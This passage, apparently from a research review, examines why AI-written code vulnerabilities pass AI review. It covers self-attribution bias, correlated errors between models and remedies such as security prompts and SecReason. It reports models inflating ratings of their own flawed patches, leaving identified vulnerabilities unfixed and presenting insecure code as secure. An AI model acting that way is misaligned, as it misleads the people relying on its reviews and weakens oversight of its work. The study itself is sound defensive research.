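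### A danger named, then left out of the check

The `build_url` function described earlier is an example. Han and colleagues recorded the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced before it delivered the function. Early on, the model listed `#` and `?` as characters that make a prefix invalid, but it then drafted a check that omitted both. It reviewed the draft, noted that the check covered empty input, concluded that this was sufficient and delivered the vulnerable code unchanged.

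The model had listed the dangerous characters a few paragraphs earlier, so the relevant knowledge was already active. The review failed because the model did not compare the draft with that list.

To find out how common this is beyond a single trace, Han and colleagues searched the reasoning of six models for words related to "secure" and "vulnerable". Among runs that contained such a word and produced working code, the code was still insecure in 5.4% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark.

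That range is hard to interpret without each model's overall rate of insecure code. The published percentages imply that the lowest figure is 2 of 37 runs by GLM-5.3-Flash on CWEval, where 13.2% of all its working answers were insecure. The highest is 11 of 18 runs by MiniMax-M3 on SecCodeBench, where its overall rate was also 61.1%. For Qwen on CWEval, half of the runs that mentioned security were insecure, compared with 35.6% overall. Runs that mentioned security were therefore insecure less often than usual for GLM, more often for Qwen, and equally often for MiniMax. A keyword search also can't distinguish a model that analyses a specific attack from one that only says code should be secure.

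Han and colleagues took tasks on which Qwen or Gemma-4-26B-A4B had written insecure code at least once, and told the model to re-read its draft and fix any weaknesses before finishing. The share of runs that delivered working but insecure code fell from 79–92% to 18.5–29.7%, although more runs failed their functional tests.

The researchers then read the reasoning in all 187 runs that remained insecure. In 72% of them, the model had identified the potential vulnerability. Sometimes it left the code unfixed on the grounds that the prompt had not asked for a fix or that another part of the system should handle the problem. In other cases it wrote an incomplete fix, such as a check against request forgery that blocked private addresses but still followed redirects. In the other 28%, about 52 of the 765 runs overall, the review focused on unrelated risks and missed the flaw.

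The 72% somewhat overstates how well the models recognised their flaws. A model that blocks private addresses but doesn't handle redirects has recognised the class of vulnerability but may not have recognised the remaining flaw. Han and colleagues don't say how many of the 72% were incomplete fixes and how many were deliberate omissions. A separate reviewer could still report a flaw that was deliberately left unfixed, because a reviewer only has to describe the flaw, not decide whether fixing it is part of the task.

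Models sometimes correct themselves without any such instruction. Han and colleagues scanned the reasoning behind secure answers and found 45 vulnerable drafts that the model had repaired before delivery. In 299 other runs, their scanner found a flaw during the reasoning and the model delivered insecure code. The model therefore corrected itself in about 13% of the cases the scanner detected. The true share may be higher, because the researchers built the scanner's rules from insecure answers, so the rules could miss flaws that models usually fix.

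DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 25 of the 45 repairs. It also averaged more than 5,000 tokens of reasoning after its draft, compared with about 200 to 1,800 for the other models. More reasoning after the draft may make self-correction more likely, though a comparison of six models can't establish that.

In all these runs, the model reviewed its code in the same context where it wrote it. That alone may not explain the failures, because *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found no significant difference between reviews by the same model in the original conversation and in a new one.

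### Are a model's own flaws harder for it to see?

The most precise estimate comes from comparing how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged their own and each other's code in the 2024 study. They correctly judged 148 of 242 of their own answers (61%) and 143 of 242 of each other's (59%). Allowing for sampling error, they are unlikely to be more than about 7 percentage points worse on their own code. This limit is fairly tight, but it applies to two old models that were told which class of flaw to look for.

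An equal miss rate also does not rule out a blind spot shared by all the models, because each would then miss its own flaws and the others' equally often. In the *SPLASH* data, the task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the choice of generator explained only 6%. Different models tend to write insecure code for the same tasks, so many of the other models' flaws in these comparisons may be nearly identical to the reviewer's own. Detecting a shared blind spot requires flaws of the same class written by people, which none of these studies included.

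The results give little support to the idea that a model is especially bad at spotting its own mistakes. They leave open whether models in general are worse at spotting mistakes made by models than mistakes made by people. The samples from "Broken by Default" could answer part of this with 890 reviews, if each of the five models reviewed all 89 programs and a repaired version of each. This would show whether any model misses flaws in its own code more often than the other models do, and how much of the 78.7% comes from flagging safe code. Adding human-written programs with the same unguarded arithmetic would also test whether models miss a flaw more often when a model wrote it.

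## Does a fresh conversation or a different model make review more independent?

Models judge their own code more accurately in a new conversation than in the one where they wrote it. A different model finds some errors that the first one misses, but experiments so far don't show whether this is because it is different or a better reviewer. Models from several developers still miss many of the same vulnerabilities.

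### Conversation, stated author and model

Suppose an agent has just written the invoice page and the developer wants a security review. If the developer asks for it in the same conversation, the model's input includes the original request and the code, which the chat format marks as the model's own earlier turn. If the developer pastes the code into a new conversation, the same model receives it as part of the user's message, with no record of having written it.

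The developer can also tell the reviewer who wrote the code, truthfully or not, or not mention the author. Finally, the developer can send the code to a different model.

People often change the conversation and the model at the same time, for example by sending the code to another company's model. If that review finds more flaws than a follow-up question to the original agent would have, either change could be the reason. If the reason was the new conversation, the developer could have started one with the original model.

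### The same code as the model's own turn

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, changed the conversation while keeping the code the same. They tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main coding experiment, models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in open-source Python projects, and rated each patch's correctness out of 10. The projects' own tests determined which patches were correct.

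Khullar and colleagues found that models often gave the same patch a better rating when it appeared as their own work, which they call self-attribution bias. The models rated patches in three formats. In the first, the patch arrived in a user's message in a new conversation. In the second, it appeared as the model's previous turn, before the user asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

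They measured the damage with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two passing patches get ratings of 9 and 6, and two failing ones get 7 and 3. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the model then raises the rating of 3 to 6, one of those three pairs becomes a tie and the AUROC falls to 0.625.

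| Where the patch appears | AUROC |
|---|---|
| User's message in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| Model's previous turn | 0.92 |
| Same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

The share of pairs in the wrong order therefore rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%. The AUROC fell because the models raised their ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones. Raising every rating by the same amount would not have changed the AUROC.

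These AUROC figures appear to come from GPT-5's patches alone, rather than an average over the ten models. A score of 0.99 is far better than models achieve on vulnerability benchmarks, which suggests that the failing patches were fairly easy to recognise. The size of the effect on subtle security flaws is unknown. Models also tended to rate insecure patches as less risky, and approve them more often, when the patches appeared as their own work.

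The bias depends on which model actually wrote the code as well as on the format. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared in Claude's own turn. That comparison changes the reviewer as well as the authorship, but the inflation was also largest across pairs of models when the same model wrote and rated the patch.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it answered and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. They did not test long agent sessions, in which the model writes code over many turns and may have only a summary of the early turns.

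A team that reviews code with the model that wrote it can remedy this by starting a new conversation and supplying the code as input. This can cost more than a follow-up question, which lets the provider reuse computation from the earlier turns. A team that asks follow-up questions should test them on code the model has just written. A test on a fixed set of other people's code could show an AUROC of 0.99 and miss the drop to 0.89. The team might then set the rating required for merging too low.

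### Telling the reviewer who wrote the code

Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues put identical insecure patches in a new conversation and told the model that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. Reviews are therefore unlikely to get much better if a prompt tells the model to treat its own code as a stranger's, or much worse if the prompt truthfully says who wrote it.

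Leaving out the author's name doesn't necessarily hide who wrote the code, because models have recognisable styles. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether models judging unlabelled solutions to short Python problems prefer their own. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time. Gemini chose Claude's solution in 63% of the same pairs and DeepSeek did so in 64%, so the other judges shared most of Claude's preference.

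Much of the remaining 11 or 12 points seems to come from a preference for documented code. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring (a description at the top of a function), Claude chose that one 84% of the time. After the researchers removed such style differences, they found no significant self-preference. DeepSeek, whose code is terse, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

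These results suggest that a reviewer model from another company could share a preference for well-documented code. They don't show that docstrings cause reviewers to miss vulnerabilities, because choosing the better of two programs is a different task from finding a flaw in one. A team worried about this preference could have the reviewer judge a version without comments, though comments sometimes state the rule that the code breaks.

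### One experiment with a second model

Rubber Duck, a feature of GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, has a model from another family check the agent's plans, code and tests. GitHub's theory is that a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots as when it wrote it. In GitHub's published evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of difficult coding problems. In May, GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing, with Claude reviewing GPT's work. But the published results don't include a test with a second copy of Sonnet as the reviewer, so the improvement might have come from having a second review at all, rather than from using a different model. The evaluation also measured only whether the agent solved the problems, not whether its code was secure.

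Song ran the missing comparison on 30 artifacts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude then planted 150 errors, five in each artifact, such as factual mistakes, contradictions and missing functionality. The reviewers were Claude itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song tested ten combinations of reviewer and instructions three times on each artifact, for 900 review sessions.

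No single review was clearly best. GPT-5.4 had an average F1 of 32% and Claude, in a new conversation, had 29%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Song then counted the errors that two reviews found between them. GPT-5.4's session on one artifact failed, so its comparison covers only the other 29 artifacts.

| Two reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, 30 artifacts | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
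| Claude and GPT-5.4, 30 artifacts | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice, 29 artifacts | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, 29 artifacts | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two reviews by Claude, but not significantly more than two by GPT-5.4. Part of its advantage over two Claude reviews may be that GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude. GPT-5.4 found 64 in its first run, while Claude found 56, 37 and 29 in its three runs. A second Claude review therefore had fewer errors to add than a GPT-5.4 review, even if it repeated none from the first.

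Song measured how similar two reviews were with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of errors both reviews found by the number that at least one found. If one review finds errors 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another finds 3, 4 and 5, they share two of five errors, so the index is 0.4. The index ranges from 0, when the reviews have no errors in common, to 1, when they list the same errors.

Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, and both found 35 of them, an overlap index of 0.41. Over all runs, the index averaged 0.52 for two reviews by Claude and was between 0.37 and 0.46 for Claude and the outside models. This fits the idea that different models notice different things, but it is weak evidence because the index also falls when one review finds fewer errors. If one reviewer finds ten errors and another finds two of the same ten, the index is 0.2, even though the second reviewer adds nothing.

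A better test of independence is to compare the combined total with what chance would give. Claude found 37.3% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 42.7%. If their successes had been independent, together they would have found

0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427 = 0.641

or about 96 of the 150 errors. They found 85. So even the two models from different developers tended to miss the same errors, as the covariance formula would predict if some errors are hard for both.

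### What Song's experiment can't settle

The experiment covered general defects, not just security flaws, and only a third of the artifacts were code. On the code, Claude in a new conversation had a higher F1 than any outside model, at 41% against 37% for GPT-5.4. On the tutorials, the outside models did better, with GPT-5.4 at 42% and Claude at 25%. Song did not test whether these differences were significant and doesn't give the combined totals for code alone. The gain from mixing models could therefore be smaller on code than it was overall.

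The records of Claude's reviews also lack the raw model output, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The automatic scoring compared findings with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. The scoring may have missed correct findings in those reviews, which would make Claude look worse than it was. Song is the paper's only author, and no other team has repeated the experiment.

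Song found that Claude reviewed about as well in the original conversation as in a new one, with F1 scores of 27% and 29%. This seems to contradict Khullar and colleagues, but Song's design would probably have hidden self-attribution bias. Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, and the published prompt supplies the altered artifact in a new user message, so even in the original conversation the reviewer was judging errors it had not made there. Khullar and colleagues found the bias to be strongest under the opposite conditions. A team should still prefer a new conversation, since Song's result gives no reason to expect worse reviews from one.

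A different model can also make mistakes of its own. An automatic classification attributed about 9% of the outside models' false alarms to gaps in their own knowledge, and most of these were reports that a real feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer with older training data might often make this mistake when the generator uses a recent library.

Song also had three models audit two small C libraries for security. Findings overlapped less between models (average Jaccard index 0.15) than between reviews in which one model took different perspectives, such as an attacker's or a defender's (0.23). Nobody checked which findings were real, so some of the disagreement may come from false alarms.

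For a team that already has one review from the model that wrote the code, Song's results favour adding a strong outside model over repeating the first review. They don't show that a mixed pair is better than running the strongest available reviewer twice. They also don't support adding a weak model just for variety, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

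### Why strong models err alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes among more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, each question has three wrong answers, so random choices among them would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

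When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect than developer on Helm. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the fitted equation predicts the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, 14 points more than for an average pair. On Hugging Face the corresponding increase was about 5 points. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of their shared errors, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

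Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake, and such questions would make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both fail. For catching flaws in the generator's code, that frequency matters more than whether the two models would give the same wrong explanation.

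Models from different companies may still fail in similar ways. Ghanem lists six things that a generator and a reviewer can share, including training data, a base model, and the tools and instructions around them. Changing the vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the base model, but much of the training data is public text that every company uses. In the experiment in which coding agents wrote a missile-launch program, Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. When the same agent system wrote both programs, 34 of 52 pairs (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems.

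A team therefore can't assume that two models will make independent errors just because they have different names, especially when both are among the best available. A weaker reviewer isn't necessarily a better choice, since it may share fewer of the generator's errors but make many more of its own.

### Shared misses in code security

Two studies from October 2026 show how much different models' findings overlap in security work, though neither used code that a known model had written. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark SecPRBench from 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight models reviewed each change once, with access to the whole repository. A finding counted only if Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the reviewers, judged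 that it explained the cause of the flaw.

The last column below gives the share of vulnerabilities each group would have found if its members had missed them independently, calculated from the members' individual scores.

| Reviewers | Vulnerabilities found | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, the best single model | 78.1% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.7% | 89.5% |
| Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM-5.3 | About 90% | 98.7% |
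| Those three and Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.9% | 99.7% |
| All eight | 91.3% | 99.98% |

All eight models missed 23 of the vulnerabilities. If their misses were independent, the expected number would be about 0.05. Most of the 23 were logic errors rather than the memory errors common in C and C++. Some flaws are probably hard for people to find too, so this isn't proof of a blind spot specific to models.

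OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found only four vulnerabilities that the newer GPT-6 Sol missed, while GPT-6 Sol found 58 that GPT-5.6 Sol missed. The three leading models, each from a different developer, added much more to one another's findings. But the four weaker models together found only one vulnerability that the top four had missed. These results favour adding a second reviewer that is about as strong as the first and comes from another developer.

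Reviewers can make the same wrong diagnosis, just as they can miss the same bug. One change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program could later free. All eight models reported a problem in the right file, but four of them claimed that the program never freed the memory, and the three OpenAI models reported a logic bug instead. A developer who saw several reviewers flag the same file might feel sure of the problem but fix the wrong thing.

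Yang and colleagues ran each model only once per change, so SecPRBench can't show how much a second run of the same model would have found. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 model configurations twice on one production codebase whose vulnerabilities were not public. Across the 48 runs, they confirmed 265 distinct vulnerabilities (coincidentally the same number as in SecPRBench). GLM-5.3 found the most. It averaged 121 per run and found 160 distinct vulnerabilities across its two runs, so repeating the search increased its total by about a third.

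Other models found vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 missed. GLM-5.3's two runs found 60.4% of the confirmed vulnerabilities, and 14.3% of all confirmed vulnerabilities were found by only one model. But finding the rest took up to 46 more runs, and the comparison doesn't show whether two runs by different models would beat two by GLM-5.3. The Jaccard index between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, so two different models with an index of 0.4 might overlap at least as much as repeated runs of one of them usually do.

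Letting a model discard findings in a second review can remove correct ones. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model recheck its own reports in a separate session, and later review showed that 680 of the 1,232 reports the models rejected were correct. Many of these duplicated findings that the models had kept elsewhere, but the recheck still removed about 10% of the distinct confirmed findings, including ordinary bugs. A new conversation doesn't make a model reliable at checking its own warnings, so a person or a test should check serious ones before anyone dismisses them.

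### What several approvals are worth

Monperrus proposes, as one safeguard, that several agents, possibly running different models, must agree before a change can merge, so a single objection would block it. This catches more vulnerabilities than one reviewer, but the reviewers' false alarms also add up, and unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it seems.

Research on models as judges of text gives a rough idea of how much weaker. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, their combined vote is worth about

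*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never bring the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

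These panels did not review code, so their numbers may not apply to code review. A team can measure the benefit on its own code. It can collect flawed programs from its usual generator, along with their repaired versions. It would then run the current reviewer on them twice, in new conversations, and each candidate reviewer once. If a candidate finds 12 flaws that the first review missed and the current reviewer's second run finds 10, most of the candidate's apparent benefit comes from reviewing the code a second time.

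## What reduces the vulnerabilities that pass both writing and review?

The remedies with the largest measured effects give a model specific information, such as which flaw its code contains or which part of an application to examine next. A general request for secure code also helps, but the benefit varies with the model and the kind of flaw. Some of the strongest results come from tests in which the tool had, in effect, been given the answers, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new code.

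Under the escape-rate formula, a remedy can make the generator write fewer flaws, make the reviewer miss a smaller share of flaws, or reduce the overlap between the flaws the generator tends to write and those the reviewer tends to miss. Nearly all the studies measure only writing or only review, so any effect on the overlap has to be inferred.

### Asking for secure code

In "Broken by Default", Blain and Noiseux tested a security instruction on five models. It lowered the average rate of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, but its effect differed between models.

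| Model | Vulnerable without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% |

Each model answered 50 prompts, so Llama's increase amounts to one program. Authentication and cryptography improved slightly, while memory allocation stayed essentially the same. The oracle may have missed some improvement, because a program that limited *n* in a way COBALT did not recognise would still count as vulnerable.

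A detailed request had a larger effect on newer agents. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code (running Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) build 100 web applications with and without an extra paragraph requiring specific security protections, including parameterised queries, security headers and access control. With the extra paragraph, scanners reported 35% fewer findings per application, and high-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

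Most of the reduction came from security headers, cookie settings and similar defaults. Ong and Vikati's agents also left out security headers, so adding a paragraph of requirements looks like an easy way to make models write that class of vulnerability less often. The experiment provides little evidence about permission checks. The paragraph included them, but scanners of this kind rarely detect when they are missing. Nobody confirmed that the findings were exploitable.

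The paragraph also had drawbacks. Median generation time rose from 180 to 350 seconds for Claude Code and from 129 to 168 for Codex. The applications declared about twice as many outside packages, and the number of high-severity warnings about known flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344. The agents often added login or session packages to applications that had no users. Andročec traced the warnings that came only from newly added packages to three libraries. Twelve applications that used alternatives to these libraries had no high-severity warnings, so naming suitable libraries in the prompt might prevent many of these warnings.

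Security requirements can also make code less likely to work. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), the share of working solutions that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86% when the model received security requirements. But the number of solutions that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. These figures imply that five fewer solutions worked, and that working but vulnerable solutions fell from nine to three. The requirements could still lower the escape rate, since developers usually notice code that doesn't work, but the sample is too small to establish the effect.

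*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. A general security reminder reduced this effect but did not remove it. The agents could identify the relevant defect in at least 64.2% of cases, yet still wrote the vulnerable pattern. When asked separately, they cited the existing style as a main reason. Fixing vulnerabilities in existing code may therefore lower the rate of new ones.

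For permission checks, stating the rule probably helps more than asking for security in general. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier agents specifications that never mentioned security. The agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy, and taking more turns did not make their code more secure. By contrast, Ong and Vikati's agents met most of the requirements stated in their prompts. A written rule such as "customers may open only their own invoices" could also help the reviewer, though no study has yet measured this effect. It is one of the few remedies that might reduce both writing and review failures for permission checks, where the two most clearly coincide.

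### Having the model predict its flaws

A model can also write its own security guidance. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to read a Python task and list five vulnerabilities they might introduce. For a function that deletes an image named in a web request, the list might include path traversal. Each model then wrote the code with its list in the prompt.

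With these hints, the share of GPT-4o's programs with the vulnerability the task targeted fell from 15.0% to 2.6% on one benchmark and from 25.6% to 13.2% on another. Results for other models were mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved on the first benchmark, from 7.7% to 2.4%, but got worse on the second, from 12.4% to 22.3%.

The benefit depended mainly on whether the list included the right vulnerability. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the first benchmark.

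| GPT-4o's list | Tasks | Target flaw without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the target flaw | 765 | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| Omitted the target flaw | 306 | 17.6% | 8.2% |

These percentages correspond to about 161 flawed programs without hints and 28 with them. GPT-4o had failed to predict the flaw in 25 of those 28. The share of flaws it hadn't predicted therefore rose from a third to about nine tenths.

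This could make review by the same model less effective. Yan and colleagues did not test review, but suppose, with invented miss rates, that GPT-4o as the reviewer misses 10% of the flaws it can predict and 60% of the others. About 43 of the 161 flaws written without hints would get through review, compared with about 15 of the 28 written with hints. The number of flaws written would fall by 83%, but the number that get through review would fall by only 64%, because the average miss rate would rise from 27% to 55%. A team that uses hints should therefore not assume that its reviewer's recall stays the same. A reviewer from another developer, or a checklist that the generator did not write, might catch more of the remaining flaws.

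### Repairing the draft as it is written

SecReason, the system built by Han and colleagues, looks for flaws while a model is still reasoning. Reasoning models often write a draft of the program well before they deliver the answer, which leaves time to correct it. The system works in four steps:

1. A parser follows the model's output and recognises each statement in the draft once it is complete.
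2. Static-analysis rules check the draft. Rules that need only one statement, such as a ban on an outdated hash function, run immediately. Rules that follow data between statements run when a function or block of code ends.
3. If a rule matches, SecReason interrupts the model and inserts a warning into its reasoning. The warning names the weakness, quotes the code and suggests a fix.
4. The model continues from the same point and can revise its draft. SecReason interrupts it at most three times for the same rule.

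For instance, if a draft puts a user-supplied name into the shell command `last | grep {username}`, the warning identifies possible command injection and suggests running the command without a shell.

Han and colleagues tested SecReason with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B on tasks where the model had written working but insecure code at least once in five attempts. The table shows the share of runs that produced secure, working code.

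| Method | Qwen, CWEval | Qwen, SecCodeBench | Gemma, CWEval | Gemma, SecCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 14.4% | 10.8% | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| Instruction to re-read and fix the draft | 66.2% | 57.4% | 63.9% | 55.5% |
| Scan the finished answer, then rewrite it | 84.6% | 67.2% | 96.1% | 77.3% |
| SecReason | 88.2% | 72.8% | 98.1% | 81.4% |

SecReason raised the share from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%. Scanning the finished answer with the same rules and warnings did almost as well, so most of the gain seems to come from telling the model what is wrong. Removing the advice on how to fix the problem from the warning lowered the share by 20 to 26 percentage points. Interrupting early mainly saved tokens, since rewriting finished answers used 1.5 to 2.4 times as many as SecReason.

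These results depend on what Han and colleagues call a "corpus-calibrated ruleset". An agent running GLM-5.3 wrote the detection rules from programs that Qwen and Gemma had written for the benchmark tasks. The rules recognised 99.7% of the insecure programs that six models wrote for the same tasks. To test whether such rules would work on other tasks, the researchers had the agent write rules from half of the tasks. These rules caught 97.0% of the insecure programs in that half but only 7.0% in the other half. The main results therefore show how well models repair flaws when the detector finds nearly all of them, which it would not do on new code.

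With Semgrep's public rules, the share of code that was both secure and working rose from 12.6% to 27.7% for Qwen and from 6.9% to 23.2% for Gemma. Most of the programs that stayed insecure never triggered a warning (180 of 222 for Qwen and 212 of 239 for Gemma). These results are a better guide than those from calibrated rules to what a team could expect on unfamiliar tasks. Calibrated rules might still help a team whose agents keep making the same mistakes in similar code.

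*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method using public Semgrep rules. When a rule matches, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt, and lets the model continue. On RiskyPy, a benchmark of tasks chosen because analysers flag their solutions, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that were secure and worked rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own code, with no analyser, raised the share to 63.5% but used 18.3 times as many tokens as writing the code once. The method with analyser warnings used 1.7 times as many. Neither of the two older Qwen2.5 models improved significantly.

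A false warning can lead a model to break working code. On BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, each application must be set to accept connections from outside its container so that the test system can reach it, but a Semgrep rule flags this setting. The prompt included an instruction to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, yet the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. The share of DeepSeek's applications that were both secure and working fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

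SecReason handled false warnings better. When Han and colleagues deliberately made rules flag secure code, functional failures rose by at most four percentage points, and the model explicitly rejected the false warning in 45% of the runs they audited. When the warning instead came as a new instruction after the answer, the models accepted it 75% of the time. A false warning may therefore do less harm if the model can compare it with its original plan.

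Both methods lower the writing rate only for flaws that a rule can describe. The missing check in the invoice function has no distinctive pattern, so neither method is likely to catch it, and flaws like it would make up a larger share of the remaining vulnerabilities.

### Gaps in fixed-rule tools

Blain and Noiseux compared COBALT with six static-analysis tools (Semgrep, Bandit, Cppcheck, Clang Static Analyzer, FlawFinder and CodeQL). Together, the six tools missed 88 (97.8%) of the 90 samples for which a solver had found a witness.

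The 97.8% miss rate for such tools may not hold for vulnerabilities in general, because unguarded integer arithmetic dominates the set and COBALT, the researchers' own product, determined which samples belonged to it. A flaw that COBALT missed therefore could not count against COBALT. Semgrep and Bandit flagged 19 of the full 250 samples, and the published counts imply that COBALT had found nothing in eight of those 19. Those eight could be false alarms or flaws that COBALT missed. Three of the tools examined only the C programs.

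On the same set, the models flagged 70 of the 89 samples they reviewed. Adding all six tools could raise that to 72 at most. For this class, a model reviewer seems to catch many vulnerabilities that the tools miss, although the experiment didn't measure how often the models would flag safe code.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) provides a broader test that doesn't rely on a competing tool. Trained reviewers examined 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written, criticised and revised, and found the vulnerability each task targeted in 39% of them. CodeQL had 34% recall and 67% precision, while Semgrep had 54% recall and 52% precision. Both tools caught the same 30% of the vulnerable programs, so together they caught about 58%, only four points more than Semgrep alone.

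A model and a static analyser can also miss the same flaw. GPT-4o repeatedly wrote a redirect check that was supposed to allow only example.com but could accept `https://example.com@evil.com`. A browser treats the part before `@` as a user name and goes to evil.com. GPT-4o presented the code as secure and neither tool flagged it. The model found and fixed the problem when Firouzi and Ghafari mentioned risks such as open redirects, so it needed a specific cue, as it did with the hints. Across the whole set, 64% of programs were secure when GPT-4o's criticism of its own code was specific, against 56% when it was general, though GPT-4o may also have given more specific criticism on easier tasks.

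### Choosing where the reviewer looks

Reviewers miss many permission flaws because they never examine the relevant code, so a program that chooses where they look should lower the miss rate. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) tests this on open-source repositories. Semgrep Multimodal uses program analysis to list the places in an application that need checking, then gives them to the model one at a time.

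| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | Cost per real vulnerability found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 with a detailed prompt | 12.6% | 71.4% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 with a detailed prompt | 9.2% | 68.8% | $0.68 |
| Claude Security, using Opus 4.8 | 12.2% | 63.6% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal, using Opus 4.8 | 43.5% | 69.4% | $0.62 |

If a set of repositories contained 100 vulnerabilities, these rates imply that Opus 4.8 with the prompt would find about 13, raise 5 false alarms and cost about $10. Multimodal would find about 44, raise 19 false alarms and cost about $27. Multimodal costs less per vulnerability found, but it costs more in total and leaves developers with more false alarms to investigate.

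Semgrep sells Multimodal, built the benchmark and wrote the prompt for the competing models. Multimodal's recall was seven to eight times that of the model alone until Semgrep improved that prompt, which reduced the ratio to 3.5. It is still credible that Multimodal has higher recall, because Duarte and colleagues' model also found far more access-control flaws once it had to examine every route.

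Neither test used code that a known model had just written. If the effect carries over to such code, systematic coverage should reduce both the average miss rate and the overlap between writing and review failures, because those failures coincide most clearly in permission checks. Many flaws would still remain, since Multimodal missed more than half of the known vulnerabilities.

### Combining writing, review and repair

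In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) tested a pipeline on 26 Python tasks with four Claude models. The model writes a program, then reviews it while CodeQL and Bandit scan it. The pipeline adds examples of related attacks and secure coding advice to the reviewer's findings. The model then repairs the program, and the scanners check it again.

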